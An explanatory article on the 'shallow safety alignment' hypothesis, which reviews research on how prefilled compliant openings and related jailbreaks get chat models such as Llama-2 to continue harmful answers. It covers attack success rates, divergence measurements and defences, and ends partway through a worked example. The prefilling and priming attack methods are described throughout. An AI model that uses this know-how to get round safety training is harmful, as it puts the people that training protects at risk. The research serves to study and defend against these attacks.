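# Shallow safety alignment: why a harmful opening can still draw a language model into compliance, and what the evidence shows

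## How chat models learn to refuse, and what the shallow alignment claim says

Shallow safety alignment is a proposed explanation for a weakness in chat models such as Llama and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a person who asks one outright for help with a burglary will nearly always get a refusal. But if that person can also write the first words of the answer, such as "Sure, here is", the model often continues with what it would otherwise have refused to provide. According to this explanation, safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces in one step) and leaves later predictions roughly as they were.

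### One token at a time

A language model never produces an answer in one piece. It takes the request and whatever part of the answer already exists, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. So if $x$ is the request and $y$ an answer of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product of $n$ single predictions:

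$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any model that works this way, safe or unsafe. Each prediction depends on everything to the right of the bar, which is all the earlier tokens, regardless of who wrote them. If the answer starts with "Sure", the model makes the same next prediction whether it generated that word itself or a user typed it in.

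Each token is also evidence about what kind of text is under way. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that half the answers to a certain request in a model's training text comply and half refuse, and that compliant answers open with "Sure" one time in five, but refusals only one time in a thousand. The word "Sure" then multiplies the odds of compliance by 200, from even to 200 to 1. If safety training shifts the starting odds to 99 to 1 in favour of refusal, "Sure" still brings them to about 2 to 1 in favour of compliance. If "here is" favours compliance by another factor of 50, the odds reach roughly 100 to 1. A network doesn't store a table of these odds, but a good predictor of text has to behave somewhat as if it did. In the example, three words outweigh a strong preference for refusing, even though nobody has removed that preference. Researchers use the term autoregressive consistency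 for this tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken.

### From text prediction to refusal

The first and by far the largest stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It has no particular tendency to refuse. If the text so far is a question about breaking into a house, the model might continue with an answer, or with more questions like those on a forum page.

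Safety training turns the base model into an aligned model, typically in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the paper that gave the hypothesis its name, quote a typical refusal from Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. When a user requests instructions for a break-in, its answer begins "I cannot fulfill your request" and runs to 325 tokens. An SFT example would pair the request with an answer of that sort, and training would raise the probability of the answer's tokens by minimising

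$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the logarithm of the product above with its sign reversed.

The second step, preference optimisation, works from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, people judge which of two they prefer, and a second network learns to predict those judgements as a score. The model then trains to write answers that score highly. For the burglary request, a refusal would score high and a set of instructions low. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the scoring network and trains on the pairs themselves. With $y^+$ for the refusal, $y^-$ for the compliant answer, $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of it from before this step, the loss for one pair is

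$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ sets how far the model may drift from the copy. The loss falls as the refusal gains probability relative to the compliant answer. Both ratios concern whole answers, so the loss comes out the same if the entire gain sits in the first word.

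Meta has not published the full training pipeline for its Llama-2 chat models, so outsiders mostly compare the aligned model with its base model and infer what the training did from the differences.

### Prefills, and who can supply one

A model receives a chat as one long string. Special markers separate the turns, and the model's answer starts right after the marker that opens its turn. A prefill is text that someone else places after that marker, for the model to continue.

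Most prefills serve ordinary purposes. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, recommended several to developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page of its 2025 documentation. Starting the answer with an opening brace makes the model produce a JSON data record without an introduction. Starting it with a character's name in square brackets helps keep a long role-play consistent. One sample on the page asks for Claude's favourite colour. Its prefill begins with a disclaimer, then says that Claude would pick green if it had to choose, and ends at the word "because", so the model has to supply only the reason. An earlier version of the page, *Prefill Claude's response*, was already online in 2024. Anthropic never offered prefilling together with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers.

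A prefilling attack uses the same mechanism with a compliant or harmful opening. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks* that an attacker needs only the ability to get a next-token prediction for any input. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are free to download) on their own hardware has this ability. A company that hosts a model can withhold it by accepting only the user's turn and assembling the rest of the string on its own servers. This protection doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it works equally well for an open-weight model hosted this way.

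Anthropic's programming interface (API) used to let users write the start of the model's answer, called a prefill. The company removed this option with Claude Opus 4.6. It gave no reason when it announced the change in its *Claude Platform release notes* of 5 February 2026, but says in *Prompting best practices* that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Claude 4.6 and later models, including Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, return an error if a request ends in a partial answer. Earlier models still accept such requests.

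Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the prefilling of partial answers as "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models" where it reports the change, but it does not give misuse as the reason. A developer can still submit an invented conversation in which the model appears to have cooperated in complete earlier turns, and Anthropic found Opus 4.6 vulnerable to that, though less so than other models. The company kept partial prefills available to the automated auditor that it uses for its own tests. Outside researchers can no longer use them, so they have lost the most direct way to test the hypothesis on new Claude models.

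### What researchers count

Two measurements recur throughout the literature. One compares models and the other compares outcomes.

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For an aligned model's next-token distribution $P$ and a base model's $Q$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

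with the sum running over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Take a simplified vocabulary of two tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer. If the aligned model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76 (with natural logarithms). If the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.02. To study safety training, researchers feed both models the same harmful request and the same beginning of a harmful answer, and compute the divergence for the next token. They repeat this at increasing depth, that is, with more and more answer tokens already in place. The aligned model would seldom write such a beginning itself, so at any depth beyond the first few tokens the measurement concerns situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary use. That is deliberate,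 because those are the situations a prefill creates.

The second measurement is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack produces an answer that a judge considers harmful. The judge is usually another language model. Qi and colleagues use 330 harmful instructions from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, have GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5, and count an attack as successful only if the answer scores a 5.

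The measured rate of harmful answers can depend heavily on who or what judges them. Vega and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 485 harmful requests, first in the normal format and then with a compliant opening already in place. One of the researchers read the answers and labelled 0.4% of them harmful without the opening and 91% with it. Llama Guard, a classifier built for this purpose, put the second figure at only 66%. It missed about a third of the answers the researcher had labelled harmful and wrongly flagged some others. Vega and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can appear in an answer that goes on to give the harmful material anyway. Some of the successful attacks produced only very general or even incorrect information, so the 91% measures compliance, not how useful the answers would have been.

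Papers also differ in what they count as a harmful answer. Vega and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it gives away something substantial, even if the model then goes back to refusing. Success rates from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both use the same judge and the same rule. Comparisons within one paper, with and without some change to the model, are more reliable.

### How the idea took shape

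The shallow alignment claim grew out of an earlier hypothesis that had little to do with attacks. *LIMA* (2023), by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities while it learns to predict text, and that alignment only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 examples that covered varied questions and answered them in a uniform style.

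People have argued about that hypothesis ever since, partly because it is hard to define precisely. *LIMA* and its successors showed that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, but *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that this does not establish how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) finds the key terms, including "knowledge" and "capabilities", too imprecise. Some supporters point to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to what a good prompt can do without training, and these may not be the same property.

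In *Jailbroken* (July 2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is competing objectives. A chat model has been trained to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a request can set these against each other. In their main example, the user asks the model to begin with a harmless-looking phrase. Training to follow instructions favours using the phrase, and a refusal would very rarely follow it in the text the model first learned from, so the model continues with the answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with "Hello!", GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful material. They worked through a chat interface, so they had to ask the model to write the opening, whereas a prefill puts it directly into the answer.

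Wei and colleagues called the other cause mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from far more kinds of text than safety training covers. A model may therefore be able to read a request in an unusual encoding that no safety example resembled, and answer it without any sign of a refusal. This account does not refer to a token's position in the answer. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, and they presented both causes as hypotheses, which they supported with attacks based on them.

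In December 2023, Vega and colleagues reported their experiment on prefilled answers, which they called priming attacks. They reasoned that a model would have difficulty backtracking once its answer had started to comply. As judged by Llama Guard, the attack succeeded in 51% of cases on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and 66% on the smaller one. They suspected that differences in safety fine-tuning affect the outcome.

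Qi and colleagues acknowledge that Lin and colleagues had already found that the differences between aligned and base models fade as an answer grows longer, though not in a context specific to safety. In June 2024, Qi and colleagues applied this idea to refusals, named the problem "shallow safety alignment", and argued that it is the single source of several known weaknesses. They define a model as having shallow safety alignment if training adapts the base model's output distribution mainly over the very first few tokens, enough to induce a basic refusal.

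They illustrate it with an extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest, and suppose that training has produced a model with

$$P(h_1 \mid x) = 0, \qquad P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 1$$

The product is zero, so the model never gives the harmful answer in ordinary use, and it would look perfectly safe in a test made up only of questions. But if someone supplies the first token of that answer, the model always produces the rest.

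This version is easier to test than the superficial alignment hypothesis because it specifies what to measure and where in the answer to measure it. However, "primarily" and "first few" have no fixed values. Shallowness is also defined by how far the aligned model's distribution differs from the base model's, whereas Qi and colleagues use "deep safety alignment" for a model that can recover from a harmful start. A model could differ a great deal from its base model at the fiftieth token and still not recover, in which case it would be neither shallow nor deep.

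### Four claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of shallow alignment tend to run several statements together, although some could be true and others false.

1. Safety training changes mostly the first tokens. This is a statement about probabilities, and anyone who has both a base model and its aligned version can check it. Qi and colleagues did so for Llama-2 and for Google's Gemma, and found the divergence largest at the start of the answer. Taken alone, the claim does not imply any weakness. A change confined to the opening would be sufficient if nobody could get past the opening.

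2. This is why prefilling attacks work. Here the claim is about a cause, and it has a rival in the arithmetic with "Sure". If compliant words count as evidence for more compliance, then enough of them may outweigh safety training even where that training has altered the later predictions. In the invented example, after the single word "Sure", the chance of compliance is 99.5% in the base model and about 67% in the aligned one. Training has plainly made a difference beyond the first token, and the attack still succeeds two times out of three. To separate the two explanations one needs models that differ in the depth of their training and in little else, or a look at what happens inside the network.

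3. It also explains other attacks. Qi and colleagues extend the account to adversarial suffixes (strings that an attacker optimises and appends to a request), to repeated random sampling of answers, and to further fine-tuning that undoes a model's refusals. How firmly they do so varies. In the text of 2024 shallow alignment "may be a source" of these weaknesses, whereas in the version for the ICLR conference Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) write that it "universally contributes" to them. There is a trap in the evidence. Almost any harmful answer begins with something other than a refusal, whatever brought it about, so the fact that an attack changes the first tokens does little to show that shallowness made it possible. Mismatched generalisation would produce the same first tokens for a different reason.

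4. Making the effect deeper repairs the weakness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on safety recovery examples, in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns to refusal, and success rates fell for prefilling and for some other attacks. As a defence this is promising. As evidence about the cause it is less clear, because additional safety training may help for reasons unrelated to depth, and one would want to see a control that received as much of it without the harmful beginnings. A repair can also hold against known attacks and give way to one that somebody designs with the repair in mind, a possibility that Qi and colleagues raise about their own method.

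## Token-by-token comparison of aligned and base models

The evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first tokens comes largely from three experiments by Qi and colleagues. The models are the base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. All three experiments use the HEx-PHI requests, and GPT-4 judges any answers the models generate.

### A refusal supplied to a base model

Aligned models begin their refusals with very similar words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" for 96.7%. To test what such an opening does by itself, Qi and colleagues placed one at the start of the base models' answers and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

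| Opening supplied | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 aligned | Gemma base | Gemma aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 0 | 85.4 | 2.1 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

So the five words "I apologize, but I cannot" make a model without any safety training look almost as safe as one that has had it. This makes sense because people who write those words seldom go on to comply, and a base model has read a great deal of human writing. Even without a supplied opening, base models turned down 48% of harmful requests in *Base LLMs refuse too*, against 90% for chat models. Base models can already refuse, so training only has to make refusal the likely way to start. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut. In principle, a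 developer could get through ordinary safety tests by raising the probability of a few opening words and changing nothing else.

The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that any real model has taken it. The table contains a small sign that Llama-2-7B-Chat differs from base Llama in more than its opening words. When both models' answers started with "I cannot", the base model still gave a harmful answer 16.4% of the time and the aligned model never did. Training must have changed the model's behavior beyond the second word, at least for answers that start as refusals.

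### Divergence along a harmful answer

To find out where in an answer training had acted, Qi and colleagues needed harmful answers, which an aligned model rarely writes. They took one for each request from a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo that had lost its refusals through fine-tuning. With $x$ for a request, $y$ for the harmful answer to it and $y_{<k}$ for the first $k-1$ tokens of that answer, the average divergence at position $k$ is

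$$\overline{D}(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $S_k$ contains the pairs whose answer is at least $k$ tokens long. Neither model writes anything during the measurement. Both read the first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, whatever they would have written themselves, and only their predictions for token $k$ enter the average.

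In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, with divergence falling from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports an early peak in three models after further training on telecommunications data.

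A divergence of 0.5 is lower than 1.8, but it isn't negligible. With only two possible tokens, it would be roughly the divergence between a model that gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and a model that gives it 0.4. "Shallow" here means that most of the change is at the start, though the two models still differ at later tokens.

Because the answers all came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the aligned and base models read identical text, and Llama and Gemma face the same test. But Llama and Gemma might not continue a harmful opening the way GPT-3.5-Turbo does. Thirty tokens in, the curve shows how the models react to GPT-3.5-Turbo's text, whereas in a real attack with a short prefill, the attacked model would have written most of those tokens itself.

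Qi and colleagues say that safety training spends most of its KL "budget" on the first few tokens. The term comes from work on RLHF, where a penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. But that penalty applies to answers the model writes itself, and an aligned model refuses harmful requests. The curve follows harmful answers, which the model almost never produces, so changing its predictions there would add almost nothing to the penalty. The curve is better read as showing which predictions training changed than how much those changes added to the penalty.

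### The two-step example with numbers

Qi and colleagues illustrate shallow alignment with an extreme case in which training blocks only the first token of a harmful answer, so the model looks safe until somebody supplies that token. A milder example shows that the probability of a whole answer doesn't reveal which tokens training made less likely. Suppose training makes a particular harmful answer of 100 tokens a million times less likely. It could do this by making the first token a million times less likely and leaving the other 99 unchanged, or by lowering the probability of every token by about 13%, because $0.871^{100}$ is about one millionth. Counting how often the answer appears would not distinguish the two resulting models. But if somebody prefills the first five tokens, the first model is as likely as the base model to complete the answer, while the second is still about 500,000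 times less likely to do so.

The chain rule gives a simple way to keep count. Let $b_t$ and $a_t$ be the probabilities that the base model and the aligned model give to token $t$ of the answer, once the tokens before it are in place. If

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{b_t}{a_t}$$

is the amount by which training has suppressed token $t$, then the $\delta(t)$ add up to the suppression of the whole answer, and a prefill of $k$ tokens removes the first $k$ terms from the sum. What protects the model after that is whatever remains from position $k+1$ onwards.

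The second model also shows how a low KL curve can mislead. If the base model gives each token of the answer a probability of 0.9, the reduced probability is about 0.78. If the remaining probability goes to a single alternative in both models, the divergence at each position is only about 0.06. A plot would show a flat line near zero, which might suggest that training had barely changed the model, even though the whole answer has become a million times less likely.

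### Success rate by length of prefill

In the third experiment, Qi and colleagues measured the weakness directly by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the first $k$ tokens of the harmful GPT-3.5 answer to each request and letting the model continue.

| Tokens prefilled | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (%) | 0 | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

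Five tokens produce almost three quarters of the maximum effect, as one would expect if most of the protection is at the start. The researchers left the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) empty because an empty prompt generally makes the attack more successful.

Even with 40 tokens of harmful text, or roughly 30 words, 43% of the attacks failed. If the model's safety depended only on its opening, more of them should have succeeded. Some of the failures may be due to strict scoring, since an answer counted as harmful only if the judge gave it the top score of 5, which a vague or half-useful continuation would not have received. When Vega and colleagues had a person read the same model's answers and applied a looser rule, they found a 91% success rate. In other cases the model may have gone back to refusing, which would be evidence that training had affected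 more than the first few tokens. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The drop at 80 and 160 tokens is also ambiguous, because a long opening may have already contained so much of the harmful material that there was little left to add.

It would help to know how often the base model completes the same openings. If it also failed 43% of the time, the failures would have nothing to do with safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) make this comparison for other models. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without built-in refusals and trained them with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. They used openings from known harmful answers to attack the models before and after this training. The attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 41.6% for Llama, from 88.8% to 60.0% for Qwen and from 82.0%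 to 34.2% for Yi.

Ordinary safety training clearly made a difference after a harmful opening in these three models, but it wasn't enough in a third to three fifths of the cases. The training and the harmful opening seem to push the model in opposite directions, and the opening often has the stronger effect.

### The same fall on harmless requests

The early peak also appears outside safety. Half a year before Qi and colleagues, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared aligned and base models on 1,000 varied requests in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the aligned model write its most likely answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token of that answer, given the same preceding text. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model would have chosen the same token at 77.7% of positions and ranked it in its top three at 92.2%. The share of tokens outside the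 top three was about as small in two other pairs, whose aligned models had been trained with supervised fine-tuning but without RLHF.

The tokens that changed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words used in refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about the smallest dog breed, the two models agreed at the position of the word "Chihuahua". The KL divergence between the models fell as the answers grew longer, and the probability that the base model gave to the aligned model's token rose to nearly 1.

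Lin and colleagues compared the aligned and base models on answers the aligned model wrote itself, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers that it would not have written. In both experiments, the difference between the models shrinks as the answer goes on. Part of the early peak in Qi and colleagues' experiment may therefore come from training unrelated to harm. For example, a chat model has learned to start answering a question, while a base model may continue the text in many ways.

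A falling KL curve could also partly reflect a more general tendency for text to become easier to predict as it grows longer. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor of a model's output, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It was two to five times lower in aligned models than in base models overall, and sometimes ten times lower at the start of an answer (1.2 instead of 12, for example). It also tended to shrink as the text grew longer, in both kinds of model. Yang and colleagues attribute this decline largely to models conditioning on their own output, whatever the task. When two models both give the same next token a high probability, they have little room to differ. If one gives it 0.98 and the other 0.95, the divergence is about 0.01.

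This can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues studied text that the models had written themselves, and they found that unexpected text makes the branching factor rise again. A harmful answer by another model is likely to contain some surprises. The shape of the curve also depends on the training:

- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it decides whether to answer. The divergence between the aligned and the unaligned version is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that carries the decision and fades after it.
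- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout on safety data, but is very low on general data.

If length alone produced the fall, these curves would also peak early. *SAVeR²* includes a comparison with general data that the original experiment lacks. This comparison separates how training changed the model's handling of harm from how it changed the model's style.

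Bach and colleagues made a similar comparison with a cruder measure. They counted the tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does, both after harmful openings and in harmless contexts. At the first three positions, there were 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in harmless ones. From about the sixteenth position on, there were 35 and 25. The count in harmful contexts is thus 50% higher at the early positions and 40% higher at the later ones, so by this measure the harm-specific part of the change is only slightly smaller later on. Bach and colleagues interpret a high count as a sign that safety training was incomplete. But a higher count could equally mean that training changed more, because probabilities add up to one and any change therefore leaves some tokens that the base model favours. They also compared the base model of Llama 3.1 with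 the chat model of Llama 3, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with alignment.

The effects of position and wording are also hard to separate. Answers often begin with the same few words, so a peak at the start of a plain curve of divergence by position may be due more to those words than to their position. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by computing the average divergence for the positions at which a word occurs and attributing only the excess over that average to the word itself.

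### What small differences can do

KL divergence can be the same whether a model has moved from its base model towards safer or more harmful text, which is why Qi and colleagues call it a "neutral measure". Kumar and colleagues therefore used the signed quantity $\delta(t)$ from the two-step example, with the model before DPO in place of the base model. They averaged it over 200 unsafe answers from their test data.

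After ordinary DPO, the mean suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3, so each token that far into a harmful answer was on average about 27 times less likely than before training. Over 80 tokens, these factors multiply to more than 10^100. Prefilling attacks on the model still succeeded 34% to 60% of the time, although by the arithmetic of the two-step example it should be very well protected.

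The likely reason is that $\delta(t)$ concerns one fixed wording. DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answers as worded in the training data, but the same instructions can be written in many other ways, so a model can be very unlikely to produce one version and still produce another. The two-step example has the same limitation because it follows a single harmful answer, whereas any harmful answer would serve an attacker.

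Kumar and colleagues also tried a form of DPO that moves from easy to hard examples in stages. It raised the mean suppression at those positions from 3.3 to 9.0 and reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to 15–29%. They attribute the improvement to the deeper suppression. That is plausible, but the staged training also made the models refuse direct requests more often, where depth shouldn't matter much, so it evidently did more than extend the old effect to later tokens.

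A small divergence can also decide an outcome. Qi and colleagues sampled answers with a top-p setting of 0.6, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 60% of the probability. Suppose the model can either turn back or carry on at some point in an answer, and training raises the probability of turning back from 0.55 to 0.65. The divergence is about 0.02, which would be invisible on a plot with a peak near 2. Yet the model could carry on before the change and no longer can, because the probability of turning back now exceeds 60% by itself.

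Bach and colleagues supply some evidence that aligned models do contain such weak preferences. At each step, they calculated how much more the base model favoured a token than the aligned model did, and lowered the token's score in the aligned model in proportion. With four-token prefills, this cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because the procedure only amplifies differences between the two models, the aligned model must still have leaned towards safety after the prefill, but too weakly to prevent compliance by itself. With prefills this short, however, the useful difference may have been in the few tokens right after them, so the result is little evidence about position 50 or 100.

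### Changing only the last layer

A study at the NAACL conference in 2025, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. It uses the word in a different sense, which concerns the layers of the network and not positions in the answer. A language model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, $h$. A final matrix $W$ then turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues left everything that produces $h$ as it was in the base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the last step, so that

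$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

came as close as possible to the predictions of the aligned model. Whatever this correction can reproduce counts as superficial, because the model reads and combines the text exactly as before and only its choice of words changes.

By that standard, refusal of direct requests is entirely superficial in Llama-2. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave harmful answers to 66% of test questions from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. With the new last layer, it gave none, like the aligned model. The result was similar for Qwen. In Mistral, the new layer lowered the rate from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the aligned version. The training questions also came from AdvBench, so these results are for requests similar to those used in training.

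However, a model needs more than an assistant's style to refuse harmful requests. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on a small set of good answers, as in *LIMA*, its rate of harmful answers rose from 66% to 84%. The model had apparently learned to be helpful but not when to refuse.

Other parts of alignment proved less superficial. On average, the correction recovered 58% of the improvement in school mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. In one problem about the price of pastries, the base model with the new last layer set out its calculation step by step, as the aligned model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The aligned model got the correct answer, 694. Chen and colleagues suggest that the correction does not supply the ability to reason and to integrate context, but they base this on a handful of worked examples and say the non-superficial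 part is not fully understood.

They also plotted the KL divergence from the aligned model at each token position for 100 test samples. The base model differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, which agrees with Lin and Qi. The new last layer removed nearly all of that early difference. Later in the answer, the difference was smaller, but the new layer removed a smaller share of it, so the changes to later tokens involved more of the network.

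That makes it risky to assume a small change is unimportant, but it doesn't establish how safety behaves later in a response. The study tested safety only with direct requests, where opening with a refusal is usually enough. The correction applies at every position, so it could in principle also bring a model back to refusing after a harmful opening, but Chen and colleagues did not test it with prefills.

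## Why training changes mainly the first tokens

Ordinary safety training gives a model very little practice at refusing after a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues offer an informal explanation for each training step. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, who wouldn't naturally write an answer that begins with burglary instructions and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from scores for its own answers. Once it begins nearly every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it rarely gets a low score for continuing one.

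For supervised fine-tuning, this follows from the loss, which has one term for each token of the example answer. If every example answer to a harmful request starts with "I cannot", the later terms train the model only on what follows "I cannot", not on what follows "Sure, here is". Training may still change what the model does after "Sure, here is", because the same parameters produce all its predictions, but only as a side effect.

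RLHF is less clear-cut, because a model that samples its own answers will sometimes start badly, and the score then depends on how the answer continues. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) works out how much the model can learn from such cases at each position in the answer.

### Expected harm, token by token

Suppose a judge gives every complete answer $y$ a harm score between 0 and 1. For a fixed request, Young defines the expected harm given the tokens so far as

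$$h_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t\big]$$

where the average runs over all the ways in which the model might finish the answer. This is a forecast that changes as the answer grows. Before the first token it is $h_0$, the model's average harm on this request, and after the last token it equals the actual score.

Token $t$ changes the forecast by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. Given the earlier tokens, these changes average out to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average over everything that token $t$ might be. They also add up to the final score:

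$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Young calls the average squared change, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[\Delta_t^2]$, the harm information at position $t$. The changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the $I_t$ add up to the variance of the harm score. Each $I_t$ is the part of the uncertainty about harm that token $t$ resolves. If a model nearly always finishes a refusal once it starts one, the first few words resolve most of the uncertainty and the next 300 resolve hardly any.

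Training lowers the expected harm by moving the parameters $\theta$ against its gradient, which contains, for each parameter, the rate at which expected harm changes with that parameter. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives this gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{Harm}(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

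Here $g_t$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $t$ more likely. Young replaces $\text{Harm}(y)$ with the sum above, which produces a product $\Delta_s\, g_t$ for every pair of positions $s$ and $t$. Nearly all of these products average out to zero:

- If $s$ comes before $t$, then $\Delta_s$ is already fixed when the model chooses token $t$. The average of $g_t$ over the possible tokens is zero, because making some tokens more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount.
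- If $s$ comes after $t$, then $\Delta_s$ averages out to zero whatever token $t$ was.

Only the products with $s = t$ remain, so the gradient is a sum of covariances, one for each position:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}}\Big[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\; g_t\big)\Big]$$

A position contributes to training only if the choice of token there affects expected harm. If every plausible next token leads to about the same expected harm, the covariance is close to zero.

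Suppose the first $k$ tokens completely settle the harm score. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. Beyond it, $h_t$ no longer depends on $y_t$, so the covariance is zero and those positions contribute nothing to the gradient. More generally, Young proves that the squared size of the contribution from position $t$ is at most $I_t$ times a constant, which reflects how strongly the model's predictions respond to its parameters. Positions with little harm information therefore contribute little to the gradient.

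### An example with two choices

Suppose a model makes only two choices. It opens with "Sure" with probability $p$ and otherwise refuses. After "Sure", it switches to refusing with probability $r = 0.1$ and otherwise gives the harmful answer. A harmful answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Expected harm is $0.9p$ before the answer starts. After "Sure" it is 0.9, and after a refusal it is 0. The harm information at the two positions is therefore

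$$I_1 = 0.9^2\, p(1-p), \qquad I_2 = p \times 0.1 \times 0.9$$

The table gives these values for a model that often complies and for one that nearly always refuses. The last two columns show the size of the gradient, which is the change in expected harm per unit change in the log-odds of each choice.

| $p$ | $I_1$ | $I_2$ | Gradient for the opening | Gradient for turning back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
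| 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.045 | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0089 | 0.0009 |

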